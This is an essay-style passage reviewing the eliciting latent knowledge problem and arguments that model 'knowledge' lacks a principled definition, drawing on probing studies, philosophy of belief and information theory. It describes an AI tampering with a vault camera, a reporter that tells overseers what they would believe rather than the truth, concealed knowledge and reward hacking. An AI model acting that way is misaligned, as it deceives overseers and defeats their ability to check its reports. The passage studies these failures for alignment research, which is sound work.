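# Arguments that latent knowledge has no principled definition, and what they mean for eliciting latent knowledge

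## What the eliciting latent knowledge problem asks, and where it relies on the word "know"

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, introduced the problem in December 2021. "Latent" means hidden from the person asking, since the information may be in the system's internal computation but never appear in its output.

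If AI systems come to predict the world better than people can, people may end up choosing between plans too complicated to follow and judging them by their forecast results. A forecast can look fine even when the outcome is a disaster. If the forecast drew on information about the disaster, it would be very useful to extract that information. Some critics object that "what the system knows" has no definite meaning, so there is nothing definite to extract. How serious this objection is depends on how much the problem of eliciting latent knowledge relies on the word "know".

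### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets up the problem with a toy example, the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they cannot work the building's many mechanisms well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences, scores each forecast video by how good it would look to a human, and carries out the sequence that scores best.

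Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The resulting videos look excellent. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may fool any set of sensors, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

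The word "knows" comes in naturally here. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. It could hardly have got this right without taking the tampering into account, since the picture no longer depends on the room in the normal way. So in some sense the predictor knows about the tampering. People can also understand this fact, because they know what it means for a camera not to show what is in front of it.

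The proposed remedy is to add a reporter, a second component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. An obvious way to train it is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and to reward the reporter for matching their answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

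To show how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to compute the probabilities of unseen variables given the seen ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and gives the matching human category. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predictor's forecast video to work out what a human would conclude from them.

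Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *T(z)* the direct translator's answer, *v(z)* the visible evidence (video and actions), and *H(v(z))* the human's conclusion from that evidence. In the training data people can always tell what happened, so *T(z)* = *H(v(z))* in every example, and any loss that only compares answers with human labels scores the direct translator and the human simulator equally. Their answers differ only where the evidence would mislead a human, and the training data contain no such case. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator gets the better score because it copies those mistakes.

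In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Training might still happen to find the direct translator, and the theorem does not rule out strategies that use the model's internals.

The goal is to get the direct translator, so it matters whether it is well defined. It is in one setting, a version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues work through in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The humans of this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that drift or flicker, each of which is a particular pattern of cells. To answer whether an object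 is at some place at some time, the direct translator adds up the probability that the predictor gives to all histories of the grid in which the object's pattern is there.

That answer is precise because the example's inventors wrote down the dictionary from objects to patterns themselves. They concede in a footnote that for predictors in general, and especially when a predictor's concepts do not match human ones (an ontology mismatch), they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay from early 2022, accordingly treats the core problem as one of semantics, or how meaning is assigned.

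### The builder and the breaker

ARC holds proposals to a worst-case standard, rejecting any training strategy that would fail on some conceivable predictor. It does so because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after they become able to, with little warning and little time to find another. The standard also makes ideas easier to test, since researchers can check them on paper against a simple imaginary predictor. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

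The research takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the human might each think. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter the strategy might produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would not go that way. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

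In one round, the builder tries to defeat the human simulator by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them. An onlooker who thinks of only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker is penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes the best inferences it can using human concepts, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses. In training, this reporter errs only when the predictor has also missed the trick, and the direct translator errs in those cases too. But if the vault's AI later finds an attack that depends on physics no human understands, it will wrongly report that all is well.

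There are limits to what counts as "conceivable". In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the world at the level of atoms, but he rejects the story because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. (A revised story with a coarser model brought the failure back.) The breaker may therefore use strange and unlikely predictors, but not incoherent ones. A sceptic about knowledge has the same freedom, and needs only a coherent case in which it is unsettled what the predictor knows.

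The eliciting latent knowledge problem relies on the word "know" in two places, one of which is the success condition. Christiano and colleagues start from an ordinary trained model and ask for a modified version that takes about as much computation to train and run, does the original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

The problem also relies on the word "know" in the breaker's burden of proof. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. Understanding has a rough behavioural test, which the model passes if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms. Whether the answer was wrong depends on where the diamond is. Only the claim that the model knew its answer was wrong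 needs an account of knowledge, and the guidance for it is informal. That claim is most plausible when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

Without the word "know", the problem would require the reporter to be right about every clear question, including those on which the predictor has itself been deceived, and no way of reading a network can recover information that the network lacks. The problem therefore has to distinguish a reporter that leaves out what the predictor has worked out from a predictor that never worked it out. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, keeps this distinction by counting as failures bad answers to straightforward questions "despite knowing better". Straightforward questions are ones that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, and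 restricting the problem to them is called narrow elicitation. This restriction limits what the reporter has to talk about, but does not define what it means for the model to know the answer.

### Seven signs that a model knew better

Instead of defining "know", Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together "strongly suggest" that a model knew better. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts a video showing what looks like the diamond on the pedestal, and the reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the room.

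1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both on this input and in the relevant training examples. Here it is about the whereabouts of the diamond, and a quick swap leaves no doubt about that.
2. The answer given and the better answer are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap has to be large compared with the uncertainty. "Yes" and "no" pass easily.
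3. The thing in question has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them. People know that a diamond in front of a working camera produces a picture of a diamond, and that other things can produce such a picture too.
4. The AI understands how the human uses the relevant words, well enough to predict what people would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever the human could judge correctly, if doing so lowered its loss. The reporter did answer correctly while the weak AI ran the vault. The breaker can stipulate that the model also predicts how people talk about diamonds and fakes.
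5. The thing in question matters for the model's original task, so that the best output depends on it. On most days a missing diamond means an empty pedestal on screen, and a predictor that ignored the diamond's location would forecast badly.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and this correlation helps cause the model's low loss. In the Bayes net version the feature is the set of variables for the diamond's position, which the predictor uses to work out the video.
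7. On this particular input, the model's output gets a significantly lower loss in the real world than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where the reporter's answer was the better one, and it does so because of that same feature.

The seventh criterion fits the problem's motivating example poorly. If the fake is perfect, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, so the forecast of that picture has the same low loss. The breaker can get around this by choosing a different counterfactual. For example, the breaker can keep the sequence of actions fixed and suppose that the swap failed. The diamond is then still in the room, but the camera shows a bungled theft, and the forecast of an undisturbed pedestal has high loss. The predictor therefore counts as knowing that the diamond is gone only if the breaker uses this counterfactual instead of the simpler one,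 and the list includes no rule for choosing between them.

Christiano and colleagues deny that these criteria are necessary for knowledge, and say they do not know how to define or test for them in an arbitrary situation. They do not treat the criteria as sufficient either, since they allow that a breaker might produce a case with all seven features in which, intuitively, the model did not really know. The builder would then have to argue the point, and "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They do not expect a formal definition until the problem is solved, and the questions they are not working on include how to define "honesty" and what it means to really "understand" what a model is doing.

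They defend this by arguing that the definition doesn't matter yet. Every existing strategy fails in some case where the model plainly knew the right answer, and by the time a strategy fails only in cases where it is debatable whether the model knew, the field will have made a lot of progress. This seems right for ruling strategies out. It is less clear how to establish that a strategy works, since one with no clear failures might still have many disputed ones.

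### What the sceptics deny

Philosophers usually take knowledge to require more than true belief, such as justification or a reliable connection to the facts. The ELK literature mostly ignores this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a statement of the problem by the AI research group EleutherAI, moves from "the beliefs of models" to what "our systems know" in a single sentence. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and set out to elicit beliefs. In this debate, "belief" covers anything a model represents as true, even if it is false, and "knows" mostly means "correctly represents". If a predictor were deceived, a direct translator would accurately report its false belief.

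The word "represents" raises the same questions as "know". Friedl and colleagues define ELK formally. They treat an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and ask for a training strategy that produces an agent that can answer questions about its environment, is honest, and chooses optimally under every shift in that environment. This definition is exact if we already have the agent's causal model. But for an actual trained network, which will fall short of these requirements, we still have to say which causal model is the network's own.

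Suppose we had every fact about a predictor's weights, its training and its computation on some input, and every relevant fact about the world. The sceptic says that, for some predictors at least, these facts would not settle whether the predictor knows that one answer is better than another without anyone choosing a threshold, a decoder (any procedure that reads an answer off a network's internal states) or a purpose in describing the predictor.

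This claim is stronger than saying that nobody has found the definition yet. Christiano admits that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", and compares it with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that seeing an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no usable information about its contents). Christiano feels that there is a precise problem here too, which the field is groping towards. A sceptic expects researchers to find several definitions that serve equally well, with nothing in the network to decide between them. The cryptographic precedent shows that an imprecise notion can become precise, but not that this one will.

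The sceptical claim is also different from saying that models know nothing. Someone who says that has a standard for knowledge in mind and thinks models fail to meet it, whereas the sceptic doubts that there is a single standard. The sceptic can still accept that some cases are clear, just as some people are plainly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest.

The doubt has three main grounds. The degree claim is that information can be more or less accessible in a network, and that no point on this scale marks where knowing begins. The observer claim is that what a network knows depends on who is decoding it and with what resources, so the same network may know a fact relative to one decoder but not another. The fiction claim goes furthest. It holds that talk of a network's beliefs is a useful way to describe and predict its behaviour, but that no further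 fact inside the network makes such talk right or wrong.

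## Knowledge as a matter of degree

Belief comes in degrees in two ways. The first is confidence. A forecaster may think rain is 60% likely, and philosophers call that figure her credence. The second is the extent to which a person has a belief at all. The forecaster has a definite attitude to rain and will give about the same figure whenever someone asks. If a person is sure of rain in one conversation and sure of sunshine in the next, no single percentage describes their attitude.

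Degrees of credence cause little trouble for eliciting latent knowledge. If a predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to the diamond being in the room, a direct translator can report 0.6. The other kind of degree is harder because there may be no single number to report.

### In-between believing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel introduced the term "in-between state of belief" in *In-Between Believing* (2001). A person is in such a state when it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe a claim or that they don't.

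Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) describes Ellen, who took four years of Spanish at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she has met words such as "anarquista", and correctly uses them as masculine when they refer to a man. She would reject the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. It seems fine to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but wrong if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

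On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of things that a believer would typically say, do, feel and infer. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that the person has the belief. How close the match must be depends on the context. Once we have described a person's dispositions, there is no further fact about what they "really" believe.

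Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that ordinary credences can handle such cases, because a credence depends on background information. Ellen's credence in the rule might be near 1 given what she usually has in mind, and near 0 once she thinks of "anarquista". An in-between state might then just be a credence highly sensitive to context. This redescription seems reasonable, but it doesn't help much with elicitation, because someone still has to say which context the reporter should take the credence from.

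Rowbottom also imagines a prankster who is sure that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin, and who skates warily but warns nobody, hoping to see someone fall in. The prankster fully believes the ice is thin but shows only some of the dispositions that usually go with that belief. Schwitzgebel can accommodate this, since an intention to deceive excuses a person from some of the usual behaviour. But an AI model that half knows something might still give the same mixture of answers as one that conceals what it knows, which is a reason to look at the models' internals.

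### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Most of the relevant experiments use large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. Researchers often examine them with a probe, a small classifier that takes in some of the network's internal activations and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging when a representation found this way should count as belief-like.

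- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right on settled questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If they were not, those beliefs could hardly explain the model's success.
- **Coherence.** A sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, and two ways of putting the same thing should get the same one. The method should also work on combinations, such as two claims joined by "and".
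- **Uniformity.** One way of decoding should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on, say, numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. To test this, a researcher could push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain.

A representation can meet each of these conditions partly, and can meet some without the others. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, built by other researchers, that were over 80% accurate on common facts. Their accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences, even after some training on other negations. The probes were therefore accurate on the original data but not coherent.

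A probe can also be coherent without being accurate. The facts of a well-made novel are consistent with one another, so a probe that tracked what is true in the novel could pass every consistency check and still be wrong about the real world. On uniformity, some evidence suggests that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false differs even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model might have one usable marker of truth for geography and another for arithmetic. A probe could also detect an accurate marker that the model never uses.

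Use is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody has a good overall understanding of how a language model decides what to output. Better beliefs help a model whether it is trying to tell the truth or to deceive.

Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold that a representation must reach to count as a belief. In their view, the better a representation meets the standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They also don't say how to weigh the standards against each other, so it isn't clear how to compare a representation that is very accurate but little used with one that is less accurate but drives everything the model does.

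### What the experiments measure

An early attempt to bring philosophical definitions to bear on models was *Defining Knowledge* (2024), by Fierro, Dhar and colleagues. They turned five accounts of knowledge into tests:

- **Strict true belief.** The claim is true, the model is confident in it, and the model also believes whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified true belief.** The claim is true, the model believes it, and there is an intelligible justification for the belief.
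- **Knowledge bank.** Knowledge is a basic notion that we cannot break down further, and a model knows whatever is in its store of known claims.
- **Intellectual virtue.** The claim is true, and the model believes it only because its processing aims at the truth.
- **Predictive knowledge.** The model probably believes the claim and its relevant consequences, and they are probably true.

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Because of this contradiction, the model does not have strict true belief. It does count as having justified true belief, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked for one. It also has predictive knowledge,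 since "mammals do not lay eggs" holds most of the time.

The failure is not very damaging, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean it as a generalization with exceptions. Read literally, strict true belief also rules out all human knowledge, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition among the philosophers; 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. But 60% of the philosophers rejected predictive knowledge, the definition closest to how engineers test models. When asked whether language models knew things at that time, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. These opinions are about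 the models of 2024, so they are little evidence about current ones. They suggest that experts disagreed about what counts as knowledge as well as about whether the models had it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge directly as a quantity. The definition uses a question, a list of plausible answers, and a method *S* that uses the model to score each answer. Every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, and the model's degree of knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which *S* scores the correct answer higher, averaged over the ways of wording the question. If *K* = 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to *S*.

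The definition is meant for comparing external and internal ways of scoring answers. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as the probability that it will produce an answer, or that it will reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a probe on the model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not simply learn the answers.

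The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external method for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus built by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW". The four scoring methods gave very different results for the same model and the same fact:

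| Scoring method | *K* |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2/8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | 5/8 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 8/8 |

*K* has limits as a definition of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues leave related facts out of it, so a model could score 1 on "Paris is the capital of France" without knowing that Paris is in France. Whether a model has full knowledge also depends on which wrong answers are on the list, since adding another plausible one could bring the score below 1.

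Related facts matter much more in *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum, Minder and colleagues. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured how deeply the model believed each one by testing whether it applied the fact in related tasks, whether the belief survived scrutiny, and whether the model represented the fact internally as it does genuine knowledge. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The team compared three ways of implanting them: persuasive instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the network, and further training on some 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true.

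Direct edits did poorly throughout. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led the model to apply most of the false facts, for example by giving an oven temperature of 450°F in a cake recipe. But when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, the prompted model often dropped the belief, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims.

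Even then, the results could be mixed for a single belief, in a way that resembles Ellen's case. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The internal evidence is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, which classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true whether they were implanted by prompting or through synthetic documents. They then trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes could separate falsehoods from truths, this does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The stricter probes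 seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise.

The later study *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading of its work. It adds a test of whether the model judges its own examples of reward hacking more favorably. Training a model to reward hack can make it misbehave much more widely, and the implanted beliefs did not prevent that. So a belief can show up in some tests without having an effect its designers intended.

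### Nine answers out of ten

Suppose a museum is closed on Mondays. Researchers ask a language model about this in ten wordings, and it answers nine correctly. But it answers yes when they ask whether a school class could tour the galleries next Monday, and it schedules the museum for Monday when a tourist asks it to plan a long weekend. The first five rows below apply the definitions from *Defining Knowledge*.

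| Standard | Does the model know? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict true belief | No | It denies an obvious consequence of the fact |
| Justified true belief | Yes, given a sound rationale | The definition does not test consequences or plans |
| Knowledge bank | Yes, if stating the fact is enough | It would then also "know" the opposite in the tenth wording |
| Intellectual virtue | Undecided | It depends on what caused the nine correct answers |
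| Predictive knowledge | Perhaps for a quiz, not for planning trips | Different tasks make different consequences relevant |
| Gekhman and colleagues | To degree 0.9 | The right answer outranks the wrong one in nine wordings |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Partly | The answers are fairly accurate and coherent, but the plan gives no sign of use |
| Slocum and colleagues | Shallowly at best | It fails to apply the fact in related tasks |
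| Schwitzgebel | In between | It has some of the dispositions and lacks others |

The 0.9 figure is based on the assumption that the model's answers reflect how it ranks "yes" and "no", and a probe might give a different figure. To apply the four standards, we would also need to find the internal representation and test it on other subjects.

Some of the disagreement is about where to draw a line. Two people can agree about everything the model does even if one thinks 0.9 is enough for knowledge and the other insists on 1. Other disagreements are about what to measure. Justified true belief and predictive knowledge differ in whether the missed implication matters at all, and moving a threshold won't settle that.

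### Whether a missing cut-off means a missing definition

A simple version of the sceptic's argument uses only the difficulty about lines:

1. The things that make a model count as knowing a fact come in degrees.
2. A definition of "knows" has to divide knowing from not knowing, so it needs a cut-off somewhere on the scale.
3. Nothing about the network or the world favours one cut-off over others close to it.
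4. A definition with an arbitrary cut-off is not principled.
5. So there is no principled definition of what a model knows.

The third premise is plausible in the middle of the scale. *In-Between Believing* gives the example of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel at university. Schwitzgebel knew Konstantin's surname well at the time, and by the age of eighty he will have forgotten him entirely. In between, he will remember the name in some circumstances and not in others, and it would be odd if the belief vanished at a particular moment. Rowbottom replies that there may be such a moment, when no cue could bring the name back.

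That would be a natural cut-off, but a very low one, because a model would count as knowing anything that some prompt, however contrived, could get out of it. *K* = 1 is also a natural cut-off, but a model would then not count as knowing something if it failed on a single odd wording. Neither seems right for deciding whether a reporter has withheld something.

The second premise is the weak one. Physicists have a principled definition of temperature, even though temperature comes in degrees and no exact temperature separates hot from not hot. They define the scale and leave people to decide what to call hot. A definition of knowledge could likewise define a scale without setting a cutoff, and *K* shows what such a definition might look like.

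Eliciting latent knowledge could then work without a natural cut-off. The overseers would choose a level to suit the stakes, much as doctors choose a temperature at which to treat a fever, and require the reporter to be right whenever the predictor's knowledge is above that level. Christiano and colleagues do something like this informally when they ask only about answers that the model "unambiguously" knows are worse. One drawback is that a training strategy's success could depend on the level chosen, since it might succeed at 0.95 and fail at 0.9. Even so, the lack of a non-arbitrary threshold doesn't imply that latent knowledge has no principled definition.

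Baldness, the other standard example of a vague property, is less reassuring because it combines more than one scale. Suppose one man has thin hair all over his head, and another has a thick ring of hair around a bare crown. The second may have more hairs and also more bare skin. There may be no answer to which of them is balder, even for someone who has counted every hair.

### One scale or several

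If knowledge, like baldness, has no single ordering from less to more, the sceptic has a better argument, because the problem would then be more than where to draw the line.

In *Inside-Out*, for example, which model knows more of the tested facts seems to depend on how we measure knowledge. When each model answered by choosing the most likely word at each step, Gemma got 22.7% of the questions right and Mistral got 18.8%. Gekhman and colleagues also let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, with the correct one added if it was missing. By that measure, Mistral got 33.9% and Gemma got 27.6%. The comparison is a little rough because filtering left each model with slightly different questions, and each had its own probe.

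Two recent papers add further scales. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability within a system of beliefs, and finds that the models' beliefs are rarely exactly coherent. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the strength of a belief by how easily it can be decoded from the model's hidden states while the model writes. There is no obvious reason why a belief that is easy to decode should be stable.

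One reply is that the purpose of elicitation rules out any scale based on what the model says, but this still leaves more than one scale. If a trace of the diamond's swap for a perfect fake remains in the predictor's activations but does not affect its forecast, the predictor scores high on a scale of how easily a probe can read the fact and low on a scale of how much the predictor uses it. The seven signs that Christiano and colleagues list favour the second scale, since they include whether a feature helps cause the model's low loss. The diamond's owner would want to know about the swap whether or not the predictor uses that fact.

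A more hopeful reply is that the scales may usually agree. Schwitzgebel thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to people because those who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the rest. If cases like Ellen's were the norm, the stereotypes would be of little use. There is some evidence that models are similar. The most plausible facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted with documents did well on all three parts of their measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, helps to predict its responses to new prompts. This suggests that the outward signs of belief are fairly consistent with each other in strong models, though they may not match what a probe would find inside.

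Agreement of this kind would be enough for many practical purposes, but not for ARC's worst-case standard, because the breaker can choose a predictor for which the scales disagree.

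## Knowledge as relative to whoever decodes the network

How easily a probe can read a fact from a network's activations depends on both the probe and the network. So if the observer claim is right, the question of what the predictor knows has no answer until someone specifies a decoder.

### Why the camera feed would know as much as the model

Information theory seems to offer a definition of knowledge that needs no decoder. Let *X* be the predictor's input (the footage so far and the planned actions), *h(X)* its internal state, and *Z* a variable that is 1 if the diamond will still be in the room and 0 if not. The entropy *H(Z)* measures how uncertain *Z* is, and equals 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. The mutual information *I(Z; X)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z | X)* is how much seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty. We might then say that the predictor knows about the diamond to the extent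 that *I(Z; h(X))* is high.

The data-processing inequality, *I(Z; h(X))* ≤ *I(Z; X)*, is a problem for this measure. The predictor computes its internal state *h(X)* from its input *X*, and computation can lose information about *Z* but never add any. By this measure, the camera feed and the list of actions count as having at least as much knowledge about the diamond as the best predictor does.

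But the vault's owner already has the feed and the list, and cannot tell from them whether the diamond is safe. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difficulty because it measures what an observer could infer with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the inputs relate to the state of the diamond. Such an observer would already know whatever the predictor learned in training about locks and thieves, could work out the consequences of any plan, and so would not need a predictor.

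In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the argument to BERT, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They assumed that no two words in context get exactly the same vector. One can then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that, under this definition, looking for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical".

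Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that real probes fall short of the ideal observer. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or simpler ones that ignore context. BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as the simpler ones, because they identify the word, and the word determines its simpler vector. Yet in six languages the estimated information was slightly lower for BERT, because the probes could not learn to extract everything from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues suggested studying how easy information is to extract, and noted that this is hard to define.

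### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition, now known as V-information. Let *V* be a family of decoders, each of which takes in *X* and gives a probability for each value of *Z*. A decoder's loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. Let *H_V(Z | X)* be the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can achieve, and *H_V(Z)* the lowest it can achieve without seeing *X*. The usable information is the difference:

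*I_V(X → Z)* = *H_V(Z)* − *H_V(Z | X)*

The family *V* must let a decoder ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, encrypted messages carry as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But for a family of ordinary text-reading programs, the encrypted messages carry about 0 bits of usable information and the decrypted ones carry much more. A predictor could do something similar for the vault's owner by turning an incomprehensible plan into an internal state from which a modest decoder can read where the diamond is. Then *I_V(h(X) → Z)* is greater than *I_V(X → Z)*, which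 is a good sense in which the predictor knows more than the camera feed shows.

The drawback is that the amount now depends on *V*, so *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as "observer-relative". In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build the same dependence into their measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They point out that the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to any such observer who lacks the key.

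### A network that stores a masked bit

A small example shows how much can turn on the choice of *V*. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let *K* be another fair bit, independent of *Z*. The network stores two numbers. One is *A* = *Z* XOR *K*, which is 1 if *Z* and *K* differ and 0 if they are the same. The other is *B* = *K*. There are four equally likely cases:

| *Z* | *K* | *A* | *B* |
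|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither stored number helps predict *Z* on its own. When *A* is 1, for example, *Z* is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Together the two numbers determine *Z*, which is 1 exactly when *A* and *B* differ, so their joint mutual information with *Z* is 1 bit.

A logistic probe computes a score, *s* = *aA* + *bB* + *c*, and turns it into a probability that *Z* is 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). In the two cases where *Z* is 0, the scores are *c* and *a* + *b* + *c*. In the two where *Z* is 1, they are *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so the average score is the same whether *Z* is 0 or 1. Because the loss is convex in the score, it is lowest when the probe always outputs 1/2. The loss is then 1 bit per case, the same as guessing with no input, so the usable information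 is 0.

Now let the probe also use the product *AB*. The score *s* = *t*(2*A* + 2*B* − 4*AB* − 1) equals *t* whenever *Z* is 1 and −*t* whenever *Z* is 0. As *t* grows, the loss shrinks towards zero, and the usable information is the full 1 bit. (Even the first result depends on the way of scoring. A linear rule that answers "1" whenever *A* + *B* is at least 1 gets three of the four cases right.)

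One reason to say that the network knows *Z* is that multiplying two numbers is easy. Decoding gets harder as the network masks *Z* with more keys. With three keys instead of one, a probe would need products of four stored numbers, and more keys would require longer products. Real encryption is at the far end of this range, and most people would say that someone who has only the ciphertext doesn't know the message.

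The following comparison suggests that this isn't just another matter of degree, with some facts buried deeper than others. Suppose a second network stores *Z* and *K* without masking, and a decoder sees only whether the two stored bits differ.

| Decoder | Masked network | Unmasked network |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sees only whether the bits differ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Logistic probe with product | 1 bit | 1 bit |

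Which network knows more about *Z* depends on the decoder, so there is no single order of depth on which to place the fact.

One could object that the second decoder is contrived, whereas neural networks are built from weighted sums. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right family of probes from a principle of this kind. They prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer states differ only by an affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A family of probes meant to reveal information rather than an accident of coordinates should therefore be unaffected by such transformations. The only suitable finite-dimensional families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

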